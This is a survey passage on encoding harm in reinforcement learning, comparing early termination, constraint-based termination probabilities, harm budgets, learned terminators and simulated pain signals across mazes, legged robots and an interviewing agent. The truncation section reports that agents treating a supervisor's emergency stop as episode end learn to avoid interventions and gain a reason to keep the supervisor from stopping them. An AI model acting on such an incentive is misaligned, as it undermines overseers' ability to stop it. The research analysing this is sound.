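However, an agent whose episodes keep ending sees less of the environment, which Sun and colleagues call *limited state visitation*. They let an agent move at random from the centre of a maze containing lava. When touching the lava ended the episode, the agent rarely got far from its starting point, so it would have to guess what to do in the places it had never reached.

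To improve generalisation, *Context TD3* extends TD3 with a recurrent network that summarises the last few states, actions and rewards. The tests used mazes 16 units wide, where the agent had 32 steps to reach a target without touching lava. The agent received a penalty of 0.1 for each step and a reward of 30 for each step at the target. Touching lava ended the episode with a penalty of 10.

| Method | Successes, easy maze | Successes, hard maze |
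|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Context TD3 with early termination | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Unlike PPO-Lagrangian, the winning method reuses old experience and has a recurrent network, so the two differ in more than their treatment of harm. In a separate test with a fixed starting point, Context TD3 did much better than plain TD3, so the learner matters a good deal. The table shows that the combination works well in these mazes, but how much termination contributes is unknown. A 2022 workshop version, *Constrained MDPs can be Solved by Eearly-Termination with Recurrent Models*, also pairs termination with a recurrent learner.

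The walking tasks give a cleaner comparison. Sun and colleagues trained a simulated hopper, two-legged walker and humanoid to move forward, with and without ending the episode at a fall. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright from the training reward because it would have made the two conditions hard to compare. Both TD3 and Context TD3 learned to move in all three bodies when falls ended the episode, but neither learned in any of them without termination. Ending the episode at a fall keeps the agent from spending most of its training on the ground. It does not change the best policy here, since a good runner would avoid falling anyway.

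Three further tasks permitted some harm per episode, such as 25 units for a simple robot driving to goals, but Sun and colleagues still ended the episode at the first unit. On a driving task that permitted 50 units, an agent trained under this stricter rule caused less harm and earned more reward than one that observed its remaining harm budget and time. Sun and colleagues also give an example where the rule must fail, in which the only way to the goal crosses a harmful strip once and the designer permits one crossing. An agent whose episodes end at the strip can never learn what to do on the other side.

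### Losing part of the future

A walker in those experiments began each episode upright and had one rule to follow. Engineers who want to run a policy on a real robot may have dozens of limits, and an untrained robot breaks some of them almost all the time. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, trained a small four-legged robot with more than 60 constraints on such things as joint torques, foot forces and body angle. Their method, *Constraints as Terminations*, makes each violation cost a fraction of the future. At every step, the algorithm computes a termination probability

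δ = max over constraints i of [ p_i × min(1, v_i / m_i) ]

Here v_i is the amount by which the step violates constraint i, or zero if it doesn't. The scale m_i is a moving average of the largest violation in each recent batch of experience, and p_i is the highest termination probability that constraint i can cause. The learning update multiplies the reward at that step and all later rewards by 1 − δ.

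For example, suppose a joint's torque limit is 3 newton-metres and the robot applies 3.5. If the largest recent excess is 1 and p_i is 0.2, then δ = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the robot loses a tenth of its current and future reward. If training brings the largest excess down to 0.5, the same violation gives δ = 0.2, so the robot still has an incentive to reduce small violations after the large ones have stopped.

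The simulated robot keeps running, and only the learning calculation discounts its future rewards, so the robot continues to gather experience and can learn how to get back within its limits. Chane-Sane and colleagues set p_i to 1 for collisions of the knees and body and for excessive foot forces. For the other constraints, they raised p_i from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which lets the robot explore more freely at the start.

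Several versions were compared on flat ground in simulation, with four training runs each. N-P3O is a constrained version of PPO that adds penalties to the policy's training objective.

| Method | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints as Terminations | 683 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O | 593 | 8% |
| Same method with every p_i set to 1 | 0 | not applicable |
| Any violation removes all future reward | 0 | not applicable |

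The last row shows a robot trained with an imitation of Sun and colleagues' rule, and the robot learned nothing. If it breaks at least one constraint at every step, every action leads to a total reward of zero, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them. Full termination helped the simulated walkers because they could collect some reward before falling.

Chane-Sane and colleagues then tested the policies from four training runs on the real robot, with 10 attempts per obstacle for each run. A motion-capture system tracked the robot's position so that it could receive the height of the surrounding ground. The robot climbed stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body, succeeding in 79% of attempts and exceeding the torque limit 0.5% of the time. It was less reliable at climbing stairs sideways, where it succeeded in only 42.5% of attempts and often did not step onto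 the stairs.

Another version made following the commanded speed a constraint, so standing still also reduced future reward. Success on the sideways stairs rose to 85% and average success to 91%, but time above the torque limit rose to 1.7%. The same mechanism can therefore make a robot bolder or more careful, depending on what counts as a violation.

Later researchers have applied the method to legged robots with arms. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses it to avoid reward penalties that are difficult to tune. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for a robot meant to work on the Moon. The lunar paper notes that the method is designed to make violations rare rather than to keep total harm within the usual budget. This covers only some constrained problems, but the paper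 describes it as sufficient for most robot control.

In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a robot's operating limits are encoded in training matters. They trained a four-legged robot on simulated rough ground with the same task reward and energy penalty, and changed only how it learned about its limits. For the limit and joint with the worst record, the robot was in violation 0.5% of the time with limits encoded as terminations, 1.9% with an ordinary penalty, and 53.4% with no encoding of the limits. The robots trained with terminations and with penalties handled similar terrain and followed speed commands about equally well, but the one trained with terminations used less energy.

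Kordos and colleagues conclude that simple penalties are not sufficient, but their evidence does not support so strong a claim. They tried only three penalty weights, applied each weight to all the limits, and trained 3 robots per weight, compared with 12 with terminations. Only the middle weight produced a stable trot. The results still show that terminations can work at least as well as a roughly tuned penalty, and that leaving the limits out is far worse than either.

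Scaling the future also brings back the problem with negative rewards. Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* that otherwise a violation can reduce the penalty for the behaviour that caused it. For example, if a robot receives a 4-point penalty for high power use that also breaks a torque limit, the update reduces the penalty to 2 points when δ is 0.5 and to zero when δ is 1.

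Their rule is to write every such term as a bounded reward that is never negative, for instance by giving up to 4 points for low power use. A violation then always reduces the robot's reward. In simulated lunar terrain, their robot never violated its strictest constraints, and it violated the others for as little as a tenth of the time that an unconstrained robot did. That comparison tests the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the rule contributed. Kordos and colleagues subtract a power penalty, which the rule is meant to avoid, and their robot still kept violations low.

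### Termination or truncation

Whether an ended episode teaches caution depends on one term in the learning update. For a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the value estimate moves towards

- r, if the algorithm treats the end as termination
- r + γV(s′), if the algorithm treats it as truncation

Truncation suits episodes that stop for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour, such as a simulation time limit. If the delivery robot's algorithm treats a bump as truncation, the robot loses that trip's reward but still counts the value of later trips, V. The short route is then worth 8 + V and the long route 6 + V, so the robot always takes the short one. To make it choose the long route, the designer has to add a penalty above 10 for bumps, and this figure no longer depends on how many trips remain.

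In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) found that this choice can decide the outcome when a supervisor stops an agent. They used simulated supervisors that press an emergency stop when they detect unacceptable behaviour. Their method, *residual intervention fine-tuning* (RIFT), starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations. It subtracts 1 from the reward for each intervention and also penalises departures from the original policy.

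One test, on a simulated lunar lander, set the intervention penalty to zero. Nothing in the reward then discouraged interventions, so the policy should have stayed as it was. But when the update treated each intervention as the end of the episode, the agent learned to avoid interventions anyway, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. The loss of all later reward outweighed the penalty for departing from the original policy. An agent that loses all later reward when stopped also has a reason to keep the supervisor from stopping it.

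Pronovost and colleagues therefore used truncation, so that the penalty of 1 was the only direct loss from an intervention. RIFT then succeeded 99% of the time in their standard lander test. It still needed the original policy to supply the goal, as they showed by comparing it with RLIF, an earlier method that they ran as RIFT without the penalty for departing from the original policy. The supervisor stopped the lander when it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, while RIFT learned to land.

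When a supervisor objects to almost every wrong move, the agent has few ways to avoid interventions other than doing the task. If the supervisor objects only to a few dangerous moves, the agent learns little from avoiding interventions about what it should do instead. In the standard test, the simulated supervisor stopped any action that was clearly worse than the best one, and RLIF succeeded 62% of the time. When the stop came 32 steps after the mistake, RLIF's success rate fell to 1%, while RIFT's stayed at 99%.

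Truncation keeps the value of the missing future in the calculation, but the agent still doesn't experience that future. Pronovost and colleagues added random errors to the supervisor's decisions. When the supervisor missed 99% of the moments that called for a stop, RIFT still succeeded 95% of the time. When false alarms were so common that 99% of otherwise acceptable episodes would contain one, success dropped to 61%, because the agent rarely saw the later part of an episode.

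Truncation also relies on an estimate of V(s′), the value of a state from which the agent has never continued. In Kobayashi's pendulum tests, truncating at a fall worked well with the learner based on soft actor-critic, which scored about 9,360 with positive rewards. A learner based on PPO scored about 1,030 with truncation and 5,500 with ordinary termination.

### Working out why the episode stopped

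A passenger who asks a self-driving car to pull over may be reacting to several mistakes, none of which would have been enough alone. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, study an agent that never observes the harm signal and knows only whether the episode has stopped. In their model, the probability of a stop at each step is

ρ(C) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − C))

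where C is the total harm so far and b measures the observer's patience. If b is 4 and each mistake counts for 1, the chance of a stop at any step is about 2% with no mistakes, 12% after two and 50% after four.

The TermPG algorithm estimates the hidden harm of each action from when episodes stopped and when they continued. A step without a stop is also evidence that the total harm was still low. The algorithm trains three networks and uses the lowest of their estimates, so that uncertainty alone doesn't keep the agent from trying unfamiliar actions.

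The agent observes the estimated running total, which is state augmentation with a learned harm signal. The learning update also multiplies future reward by 1 − ρ(C), the estimated probability of surviving the step. This factor acts as a discount factor read as a survival probability, but it falls as harm accumulates. Chane-Sane and colleagues' 1 − δ also discounts future reward this way, but their designer chooses the probabilities, whereas TermPG estimates them.

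Tennenholtz and colleagues tested TermPG in a driving game where the agent earns reward for overtaking. In one version, collecting coins secretly annoyed the passenger. In another, five people marked when they would have stopped the car, and a model trained on 512 of these stops simulated the passenger. The table gives average task reward over five training runs. It also includes results for a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, where keeping the paddle in certain places raised the chance of a stop.

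| Method | Coins | Human stops | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy learning | 5.3 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| With a fixed penalty for being stopped | 5.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| With a memory of past steps | 3.4 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| TermPG without the adjusted discount | 6.9 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

The agent with a memory could in principle have computed the running total, but it did no better than ordinary learning in most tasks. A fixed penalty for being stopped helped with the human stops and hurt in Breakout. When Tennenholtz and colleagues instead had TermPG subtract its own harm estimate from the reward at every step, the results were again mixed, with scores of 11.8 for the human stops but 6.0 for coins and 2.3 for Breakout. The last row of the table shows that seeing the estimated harm was not enough, since the agent scored below ordinary policy learning in Breakout when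 the update no longer accounted for the rising chance of a stop.

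## What does an agent gain from observing harm?

Observing harm can help an agent in two ways. An agent with a harm budget needs to know how much of that budget is left before taking another risk. An agent whose body wears out, such as a robot with a grinding joint, can use readings of the damage to find work that is easier on the joint.

To see what the first use is worth, suppose the delivery robot makes two trips per episode and may bump into someone at most once, as a hard constraint. As in the original example, it keeps its reward after a bump. A robot that observes its remaining budget takes the short route first. If it doesn't bump into anyone, it takes the short route again and earns 20 in total. If it does, which happens one time in five, it switches to the long route and earns 16 in total. It earns 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 16 = 19.2 on average and never breaks the constraint.

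A robot that can't see the budget has to fix its plan in advance. Two short trips would cause two bumps in 4% of episodes, so it can take the short route only once, and it earns 16. This plan works only if the robot knows which trip it is on. If both trips look the same to it, any plan that sometimes takes the short route will sometimes take it twice, so it has to take the long route both times and earns 12.

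The advantage grows with the length of the shift. With ten trips and still only one bump allowed, a robot that observes the budget takes the short route until its first bump and averages 77.9, while a robot that observes only the trip number can risk just one short trip and earns 64.

Seeing the budget also lets a smaller penalty enforce the constraint. Suppose a second bump replaces that trip's reward with −n. After one bump, a robot that sees the budget expects 8 − 0.2n from the short route and 6 from the long one, so it switches to the long route once n exceeds 10. A robot that can't see the budget incurs the penalty in only 4% of episodes if it takes two short trips. Those trips score 19.6 − 0.04n on average, so it prefers them to the 16-point plan until n exceeds 90.

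### The budget in Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, built this bookkeeping into a wrapper around the environment, so that an ordinary learning algorithm can use it almost unchanged. The name is short for "safety augmented". The remaining budget z starts at the permitted total d, and after each step the wrapper updates it to

z′ = (z − c)/γ_c

where c is the harm signal and γ_c is a discount factor for harm. When later harm counts for less, the same budget covers more of it, and the division keeps track of this. With γ_c = 0.9, for example, one unspent unit covers about 2.9 units of harm ten steps later. In the experiments γ_c was 1, so the wrapper simply subtracted. It also divided the budget by d, so that the agent always saw a number that started at 1.

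The wrapper then changes the reward:

- r, while z is at or above zero
- −n, once z is below zero

Harm is never negative, so once the agent exceeds its budget it can't get back under it, and it receives a reward of −n at every remaining step. With a finite n, this is an ordinary MDP in which the best action depends only on the state and the remaining budget, so the robot no longer has to randomise as it did under an average limit. Sootla and colleagues prove that as n grows, the optimal values approach those under an infinite penalty.

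They tested each method with five random seeds and usually 100 test episodes per seed. On a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright with a budget of 30, they added the wrapper to PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic. All three stayed within the budget in every test episode, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO exceeded it in some. The paper's title describes the learning as "almost surely safe", but 500 episodes without a violation are not enough to show that, because a policy that failed once in a thousand episodes would pass such a test about 60% of the time.

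On a double pendulum with a budget of 40, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average hid episodes in which they behaved much like an agent with no constraint. TRPO with the wrapper had the best overall result.

Results were more mixed on a Safety Gym navigation task with a budget of 20. The wrapped agent exceeded the budget in only a few episodes, whereas Lagrangian TRPO and CPO did so regularly. In most episodes it earned as much reward as Lagrangian TRPO, but in a few it seemed to give up the task to stay safe, which lowered its average reward.

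Because the budget is an input, a designer can change it after training. Agents trained with a budget of 60 did about as well on budgets of 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets, though they exceeded the limit in some episodes. Agents trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within the limits more reliably. Changing a penalty weight, by contrast, means training the agent again.

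Sootla and colleagues tested what the observation contributed by removing the budget from the input while keeping the changed reward. On the double pendulum, the agent left much of its budget unused, like the delivery robot that can risk only one short trip, and did considerably worse at the task. On the single pendulum, removing the budget only slightly reduced performance. Episodes there start from nearly the same position and go much the same way, so the agent can estimate its remaining budget from how far the episode has progressed. A test on such a task could wrongly suggest that the observation is useless.

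The size of n mattered less than one might expect. Raising it from 0 to 100 on the double pendulum reduced the number of episodes over budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 led to more of them again, probably because such large values caused numerical problems when ordinary scores per step lay between zero and one. Sootla and colleagues used 200. Their method does not prevent violations during training, because the agent has to exceed the budget before it can learn the consequences.

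### Counting harm in other ways

Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, use an even smaller example to argue for a running total of harm. The environment has two states, and an episode lasts ten steps. One state is profitable but harmful, and the agent may spend only five steps there. It should stay for five steps and then leave, but if it observes only its current state, it can't tell the fifth step from the first. The choice of five slightly weakens the example, because an agent that can move freely between the states can alternate and spend exactly five steps in the harmful one without counting. With a limit of four or six, alternating no longer gives the best result.

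Their algorithm divides the total so far by the limit and includes the result in the observation. It caps this number just above 1, because an agent that has broken the limit should act the same however far over it is. To give the agent a reason to stay within the limit, the algorithm uses a second network, the *safety critic*, which estimates the probability that the episode will end within the limit. The algorithm multiplies each reward by this probability raised to a power k. After one bump, for instance, the delivery robot has a 0.8 chance of getting through a short trip safely, so the reward of 10 shrinks to 8 when k is 1, 6.4 when k is 2 and 5.1 when k is 3. With k at 3, the robot does better by taking the long route for a reward of 6.

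Mhamed and Gu also trained one policy that observed the running total of harm and one that didn't, on a task where a ball earns more by rolling faster. Each step above a speed of 2.5 counts as one unit of harm, and the limit is 25 units in 250 steps. Both policies reached similar returns, but the one that observed the total learned faster. After both had accelerated, the policy with the total held its speed and the other slowed down, probably because it was likely to reach the limit but had no input showing when. Since the comparison includes only one policy of each kind, it is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement of the effect.

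Some rules concern the order of events, and a running total of harm does not help an agent follow them. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) write such rules as *finite automata*, simple machines that move between a few states as events occur. One rule forbids a robot to jitter by moving left, right, left, right. The automaton's state records how much of the forbidden pattern the robot has completed, and the agent observes this state along with its usual observations.

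The test covered 12 Safety Gym tasks and used PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 25 in both conditions. The automaton tracked how close the robot was to the nearest hazard, in ten levels. The table shows the number of tasks on which the agent that observed the automaton's state did better.

| Measure | Better with the automaton's state |
|---|---|
| Reward at the end of training | 7 of 12 |
| Violations at the end of training | 9 of 12 |
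| Harm rate over the whole of training | 11 of 12 |

Quint and colleagues report that the added observation *strictly dominated* the baseline on 6 of the 12 tasks, meaning it was at least as good on both reward and harm and better on at least one. That count is correct if harm is measured as the harm rate over training, but it drops to 4 if harm is measured as violations at the end of training. On one box-pushing task, harm during training fell from 54% to 6% of the unconstrained agent's level, but reward also fell, from 69% to 55%.

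The automaton's state was computed from information the robot already had from its distance sensors, so the added input contained nothing new. The improvement must come from presenting a relevant fact in a form that a network can use easily. Learning was slower at first, while the network adjusted to the new input.

Yu and colleagues use a running total for a theoretical purpose. They study tasks without episodes, where the limit applies to the long-run average. A Lagrange multiplier causes difficulty there because every adjustment changes the reward, and with it the values the agent is trying to learn. Their algorithm leaves the reward rule fixed and puts the changing quantity into the state. For a delivery robot with a limit of 0.1 bumps per trip, the added number z rises by 0.9 after a trip with a bump and falls by 0.1 after a trip without one. The reward becomes

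r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the new total and Φ is the *Huber potential*:

- Φ(z) = 0 when z is at or below 0
- Φ(z) = Λz²/(2W) when z is between 0 and W
- Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) when z is above W

The constants Λ and W set how steeply the penalty for excess harm rises and where it stops getting steeper. Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel, so the agent's total score is its ordinary reward minus Φ of the final excess. The delivery robot's switching point is 20, so risking more bumps stops raising its score roughly where the slope of Φ reaches 20. The excess then settles near that level instead of growing in proportion to the number of deliveries, provided Λ is above 20.

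Yu and colleagues use this construction to prove that both the lost reward and the total excess harm grow no faster than about √T over T steps. Earlier algorithms that were practical to compute guaranteed only T^(2/3). For a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is 1,000 units and the earlier one is 10,000. The algorithm is efficient only in theory, because its number of operations grows with T^(5/2), which for a million steps is 10¹⁵ before multiplying by the size of the problem. It also requires a finite set of states and a harm signal known in advance.

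### Harm as a change inside the agent

Animals don't count their injuries against an allowance. They sense the condition of their bodies, and hunger or pain changes what they do. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning* models this by computing reward from the body's internal state. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method. Each internal variable, such as water or temperature, has a *set point*, the level that is best for the organism. The *drive* d(H) measures how far the internal state H is from the set point, and the reward for an action is the reduction in drive:

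r = d(H) − d(H′)

where H′ is the internal state after the action. Suppose an animal's set point is 10 units of water. If it has 4, drinking 3 units reduces its distance from the set point from 6 to 3 and gives a reward of 3. If it already has 10, the same drink takes it 3 units past the set point and gives a reward of −3.

An agent that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards also minimises the discounted sum of its future deviations from the set point. This would not hold without discounting, because gains and losses along the way would cancel and every path from the same starting point to the set point would earn the same total. In one simulation, an animal that hears a bell before each exposure to cold learns to start shivering at the bell, which warms it before the cold arrives.

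If bodily damage is one of the internal variables, an injury reduces a homeostatic agent's reward and healing restores some of it. The agent's reason to avoid injury therefore comes from the definition of reward, but observing its internal state lets it work out which actions will help.

### An evolved warning signal

*Evolving Afferent Architectures* (Maass, Janzen et al., 2026) applies a related idea to a simulated bricklayer's knee. Afferents are nerve pathways that carry signals from the body to the brain. The simulation has 64 artificial afferents. Each responds to its own mixture of stress, strain and shear in the knee, and its activity fades gradually when the load stops. A weighted average of their activity gives one warning signal between 0 and 1.

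An evolutionary search sets the sensitivity of the artificial afferents. It trains a PPO agent with each candidate design, then measures how well the agent works and how much damage it causes. The agent observes the warning signal and loses reward in proportion to it. It loses further reward for actual damage and for situations that resemble remembered injuries.

Maass and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Average task performance over a range of ages was as follows:

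| Version | Task performance |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.166 |
| Hand-designed afferents | 0.012 |
| No warning signal, only feedback from actual damage | −0.024 |

The conclusion that the warning signal is essential is based on removing it, which takes away an input and a penalty at the same time. The result therefore can't show whether the agent needed to observe the signal, to be penalised by it, or both.

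Another test removed a component that predicts how a healthy knee would behave and raises the signal when the real one differs. Without it, accumulated damage rose from about zero to 4.0. (The reported value for the full system is slightly negative, although the paper defines damage as non-negative.) The evidence about memory is contradictory. An agent without memory scored 0.164 at age 20 and 0.488 at age 60, which is far better than the full system's average. The paper calls memory beneficial when presenting these results but "not consistently beneficial" in its limitations.

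### Two thousand simulated knees

A later study, *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026), shows more clearly what sensing damage can do. Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli, the process that normally produces pain. The study's "felt cost" is just the name of a number, and nothing in the simulation is meant to have feelings.

The agent is a floor layer who works from age 16 until 65 at the latest. Once a year, it decides how to divide its time among eight kinds of working day. Kneeling to lay floors pays best but puts the most load on the knee. The career ends when knee wear leaves the agent unable to produce half of a healthy worker's output. Knees wear at different rates, and the agent can't observe its own rate. It can't safely test for it either, because any test that would reveal the rate also wears the knee.

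The warning signal is *load-gated*, meaning that it appears only while the agent does the work that causes it. The same work produces a stronger signal as the knee deteriorates. This makes it easy to tell which activity is responsible, but the warning disappears when the activity stops.

The agent's decision rule does not subtract the signal from the reward. It uses a ceiling:

maximise Σ a_j y_j subject to Σ a_j c_j ≤ 0.38

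Here a_j is the share of time spent on activity j, y_j is the output the agent expects from it, and c_j is the harm the agent remembers feeling from it. The limit of 0.38 comes from measurements of the stress at which cartilage begins to fail. This encoding combines an observation with a limit. The limit applies to each year's plan, using remembered harm, not to an average over many lives.

The agent assumes that work it hasn't tried causes no discomfort. When kneeling work pushes it over the ceiling, it therefore moves to the best-paid work it hasn't tried, which may not be the gentlest. In the simulation this is carpet laying, which has a load of 75, compared with 90 for kneeling. The agent learns how much discomfort carpet laying causes only by trying it, so it moves towards gentler activities one at a time.

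This process depends on memory. Once the agent stops kneeling, the signal from kneeling stops too, and an agent that forgets it will see kneeling as free again. Maass ran the same 2,000 simulated bodies under each rule:

| Rule | Average age at end of career | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Works at full effort, senses nothing | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Senses, but remembers only the latest period | 56.2 | 34.3 |
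| Senses and remembers | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

Sensing and remembering together added 4.4 years. An agent that remembered only the latest period gained only about one of those years, and it went back to heavy work 6.6 times in an average career. An agent that kept no readings gained nothing, because every cost was zero whenever it made a decision and the ceiling never applied. With full memory, 69% of the bodies worked longer and none stopped earlier, although 23% produced less over their careers.

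The last row shows that an agent that knows in advance which work is gentle can last even longer, at some loss of output. Maass does not use this agent as the baseline because a newcomer to the trade would not know this. The results depend on the choice of baseline and on the freedom to overwork. A good rule can make the warning signal unnecessary, and even counterproductive. When Maass also capped kneeling for everyone, as a workplace rule might, sensing and remembering shortened careers by an average of one year, and 44% of bodies lost time.

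Memory isn't always useful either. Maass tested a simulated care robot that lifts patients and has sensors in its motors. The robot can calculate from the sensor readings how much wear any activity would cause, including ones it hasn't tried. It served 323 months using only the current signal, compared with 52 months without the signal. Adding memory reduced this to 289 months, because the robot could already calculate which work was gentle and memory only made it overcautious.

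### Why a trained agent gained only 0.65 years

The floor layers in the table followed a hand-written rule. Maass also trained agents with PPO on a large population of simulated bodies, with and without the warning signal. For these agents, the signal added only 0.65 years to the average career and reduced output.

Training across many bodies teaches caution by itself. Over thousands of simulated careers, an agent learns roughly when a typical knee fails and can reduce its heavy work in time. Without the signal, the trained agent worked until age 59.2, four years longer than the full-effort agent. The signal could therefore add only information about how a particular knee differs from the typical one.

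A toy example in the paper separates the two effects. A worker has 100 days, and earns 1 unit per day from heavy work or 0.75 from light work. Heavy work starts to cause damage after a hidden day, and ten days of damage end the career. If every worker's hidden day is day 50, a worker who always does heavy work stops on day 60 with 60 units. A worker who sees a warning can switch to light work on day 60 and finish with 90. A worker taught by the population's experience to switch on day 60 also earns 90 without the warning, so the warning adds 30 units only for an untaught worker. If the hidden day can fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the warning adds about 28 units for the untaught worker and 10 for the taught one.

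In any test where researchers train an agent, remove an observation and measure the difference, a small difference may mean that the observation is worthless, or that training has already taught the agent most of what the observation would have revealed. Even the 0.65 years gained in the knee study may overstate the signal's value. The trained agent without the signal had not learned the best fixed schedule Maass found, which lasted until 61.6, so part of the gain may reflect incomplete training.

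### Does observation alone teach caution?

In all of these systems, something besides the observation gave the agent a reason to avoid harm, such as the floor layer's limit or the bricklayer's penalties. Without such a reason, observing harm should not make an agent more careful. The robot that sees its bumps, for example, gets the same reward whether or not it bumps into anything.

Experiments support this argument. When Sootla and colleagues kept the budget visible to the agent on the double pendulum but restored the ordinary reward, the agent behaved like TRPO with no constraint. Quint and colleagues ran a similar test on two simulated robots, a running "cheetah" that should not jitter and an arm that should not use too much force. The agent observed the automaton's state in every row but the first.

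| Penalty weight | Cheetah: violations per episode | Cheetah: reward | Arm: violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no added observation | 82.8 | 1,555 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 80.6 | 1,459 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 2,055 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 62.3 | 2,524 | 0 |
| 100 | 43.3 | 1,495 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 16.7 | 639 | 0 |

Adding the observation without a penalty changed violations by less than the spread between runs. With the observation added, even the smallest penalty removed nearly all of the arm's violations. The cheetah needed much larger penalties. Moderate penalties also made it run better, presumably because they reduced jittering, which wastes effort.

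Observation can be enough when harm already reduces the agent's later reward. In Maass's simulated fleet, for example, each machine chooses among eight similar kinds of work, one of which is dangerous for it because of a hidden defect. After a first incident, another becomes 14 times as likely, and the third puts the machine out of service. PPO agents that observed and remembered a damage signal, and were penalized according to it, lost 15% of their machines. Without the signal they lost 55%, and without the memory 53%. When only the penalty was removed, they lost 9%, which was not a significant difference. A machine that is out of service earns no further reward, so the agents had good reason to use the signal even without a penalty.

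Maass then changed the rules so that incidents never put machines out of service. They still happened and still produced a signal, but they carried no penalty. Seeing the damage did not make these agents avoid its source. Over the ten steps after a first incident, they gave the dangerous kind of work 15% more time than the other kinds. Part of this excess may predate the incident, since a machine is most likely to be injured by work it does a lot.

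With the penalty, the excess fell to 3%. Those agents no longer favoured the dangerous work, but they didn't avoid it either, and their average score was 0.79, compared with 0.89 without the penalty. The paper is inconsistent about the penalty's effect on the trained floor layers. In one table, 9.7% lost their trade early without the penalty and 1.8% with it, but according to an appendix, the penalty had no effect.

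## What do direct comparisons of the encodings show?

A direct comparison keeps the task, the learning algorithm and the harm detector fixed and changes only how the harm signal enters training. Penalty, observation and early termination can each be on or off, which makes eight combinations. Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo (2026), in *Dialogue Telemetry*, tested six of them on an agent that interviews witnesses. Benchmarks cover more methods, but those methods usually differ in more than how they treat harm.

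### An interviewer that repeats itself

The simulated agent works for a search-and-rescue team and questions a witness about a missing hiker. It needs information on eight topics, such as the hiker's last known location, medical needs and planned route. Each topic has a completeness score from 0 to 1 and counts as resolved at 0.8. At every turn, the agent picks one of 47 combinations of topic and questioning style, and a template turns the choice into a question. The witness's answers come from replies a language model wrote in advance. The agent is a policy trained with PPO, not a language model. An interview lasts at most 25 turns.

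Harm in this experiment means an unproductive conversation, not an injury. An interviewer who keeps asking about the same car park learns nothing new and may lose the witness's patience. The harm signal is a *stalling index* that covers the last three turns. When the latest question returns to a topic, the index is

SI = ½ D [ (n − 1)/3 + (1 + s)/2 ], where D = 1 − min(1, 5g)

Here n is the number of questions on that topic in the last three turns, s measures how little the latest answer changed the overall meaning of the answers on that topic, and g is the amount it added to the completeness score. If the agent asks about the location for the second time in three turns and gets nearly the same answer, with s = 0.9 and g = 0.02, the index is 0.58. If g is 0.2 or more, D and the index are both zero, so productive follow-up questions don't count as stalling. Further scaling lowers the values.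 In a scripted interview with two deliberate stalls, the index averaged between 0.25 and 0.45 during the stalls.

Every turn costs the agent a small fixed amount of reward, and resolving all eight topics earns 10. Panagopoulos and colleagues compared three versions:

- The baseline observes the completeness scores and the time elapsed.
- The observing agent also receives the stalling index and, for each topic, an estimate of how much there is still to learn.
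- The penalised agent observes the same things and loses reward in proportion to the index.

They trained each version under two rules. Under the standard rule, an interview ends when the agent has resolved every topic or run out of turns. Under the stall rule, it also ends when the index reaches 0.10, as if the witness had given up. Each combination of version and rule had 25 training runs of 50,000 steps. The table gives averages at the end of training and, for the number of topics, the standard deviation between runs.

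| Agent | Standard rule: topics resolved | Standard rule: stalling index | Stall rule: topics resolved | Stall rule: stalling index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.9 ± 3.1 | 0.067 | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 0.18 |
| Observation | 8.0 ± 0 | 0.001 | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 0.21 |
| Observation and penalty | 6.6 ± 2.6 | 0.001 | 7.2 ± 2.0 | 0.001 |

The observing and penalised agents differ only in the penalty, so comparing them isolates its effect. Under the standard rule, the observing agent resolved all eight topics, while the penalised agent averaged 6.6. The penalty produced no extra caution, since both agents had almost stopped stalling. Repeating a question wastes a turn, and each turn reduces reward, so the observing agent had a reason to avoid stalling even without a penalty. Panagopoulos and colleagues attribute the lower average to overcautious exploration. The large spread suggests that most penalised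 runs still did well and a few failed badly, rather than all doing slightly worse.

Under the stall rule, the order reverses. Agents resolved 2.4 topics with observation alone and 7.2 with observation and the penalty. Comparing the observing agent under the two rules also isolates the effect of termination. Its stalling index rose from 0.001 to 0.21 when stalling ended the interview, so adding termination as an encoding of this harm made stalling far more common.

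The jump from the baseline's 1.9 topics to 8.0 doesn't show that observing the stalling index helped, because the baseline also lacked the eight progress estimates. No agent had the penalty without the extra observations. Sootla and colleagues ran more complete tests on a double pendulum, removing the observation and the changed reward separately.

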